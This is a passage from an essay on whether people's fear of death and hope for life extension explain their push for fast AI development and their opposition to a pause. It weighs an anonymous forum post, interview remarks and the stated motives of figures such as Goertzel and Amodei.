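### Whether fear of death explains the hurry

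*Saying the quiet part out loud*, written anonymously, openly states a selfish wish that AI arrive at the last possible moment that still saves the author and people close to them. The author had never met anyone else who said this, but suspected that many people secretly agree and keep quiet because gambling with civilisation for one's own sake sounds sociopathic. If so, some opponents of a pause might be hiding their real reason, perhaps even from themselves.

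Taken literally, the wish is not accelerationist, because the last possible moment for a healthy thirty-year-old could be fifty years away. The author did worry in 2023 that governments might impose a pause and never lift it, which is a reason to oppose a pause even for someone who doesn't want AI soon.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has suggested a similar motive. According to Alex P, she said in an interview that many people may oppose slowing AI because they see AGI as a genie that will solve aging and bring a transhumanist future they would otherwise die too early to see. If she is right, opposition to slowing AI should rise with age among people who want much longer lives and think AI can provide them, which a survey could check.

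*Saying the quiet part out loud* links to an anonymous poll of its readers but gives no results. Even good results would be weak evidence about the public, because readers of a forum about AI risk and immortality are an unusual group. The paper also acknowledges a problem with the theory, which is that many online accelerationists already write under pseudonyms, so they could admit to fearing death with little harm to their reputations.

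*Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI* adds that most of the important people in AI know about longevity research and that a handful have invested in it. Such investments show an interest in longer life or in profit, but not why someone builds AI quickly. An investor who thought that only AI could defeat aging would have less reason to invest in biology.

Goertzel gives a more informative account of his own motives. He says he began with curiosity and the pleasure of tinkering, and only later became convinced that AGI could do radical good and might be needed to keep humanity from destroying itself. If so, he would probably have worked on AI even if it had no bearing on death. He also has a commercial interest in longer lives, as a co-founder of Rejuve.AI, a company that collects health data to study aging. Lifespan Research Institute's *Rejuve.AI* quotes the company's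 promises to "democratize longevity, globally" and to help users earn money from their data.

Häggström thinks Amodei's main motives are glory and ambition, more than strictly commercial gain. He bases this partly on the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes of courage in dark circumstances and declares that there is "no time to lose". But someone who sincerely wants to cure disease could write the same words, and it is hard to identify a motive from a text written to persuade.

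Wood blamed the haste on profit, prestige and geopolitics as well as despair about aging. A commenter on *Saying the quiet part out loud* stressed geopolitics, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would give one country an overwhelming advantage over the others. The commenter cited American limits on China's access to advanced chips as evidence that governments already think this way.

A person who wants fast AI out of fear of death usually holds four beliefs: death is very bad, technology can defeat it, they and the people they love will die by default, and superintelligence within their lifetime is the best chance of preventing this. Turchin seems to hold the first three and has often expected superintelligence to complete the defeat of death, yet he warns about AI more than almost anyone in his movement. Istvan shares much of this outlook and has become more cautious. People with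 these beliefs will demand speed only if they also think that the risk is low or that waiting will not reduce it.

Batin once described the fight for life as a game of "low odds but with incredibly high gains". He meant research on aging, where a failed experiment wastes money and time but leaves people free to try again. An accelerationist can describe building superintelligence in nearly the same words, but a failure there could kill the people it was meant to save.
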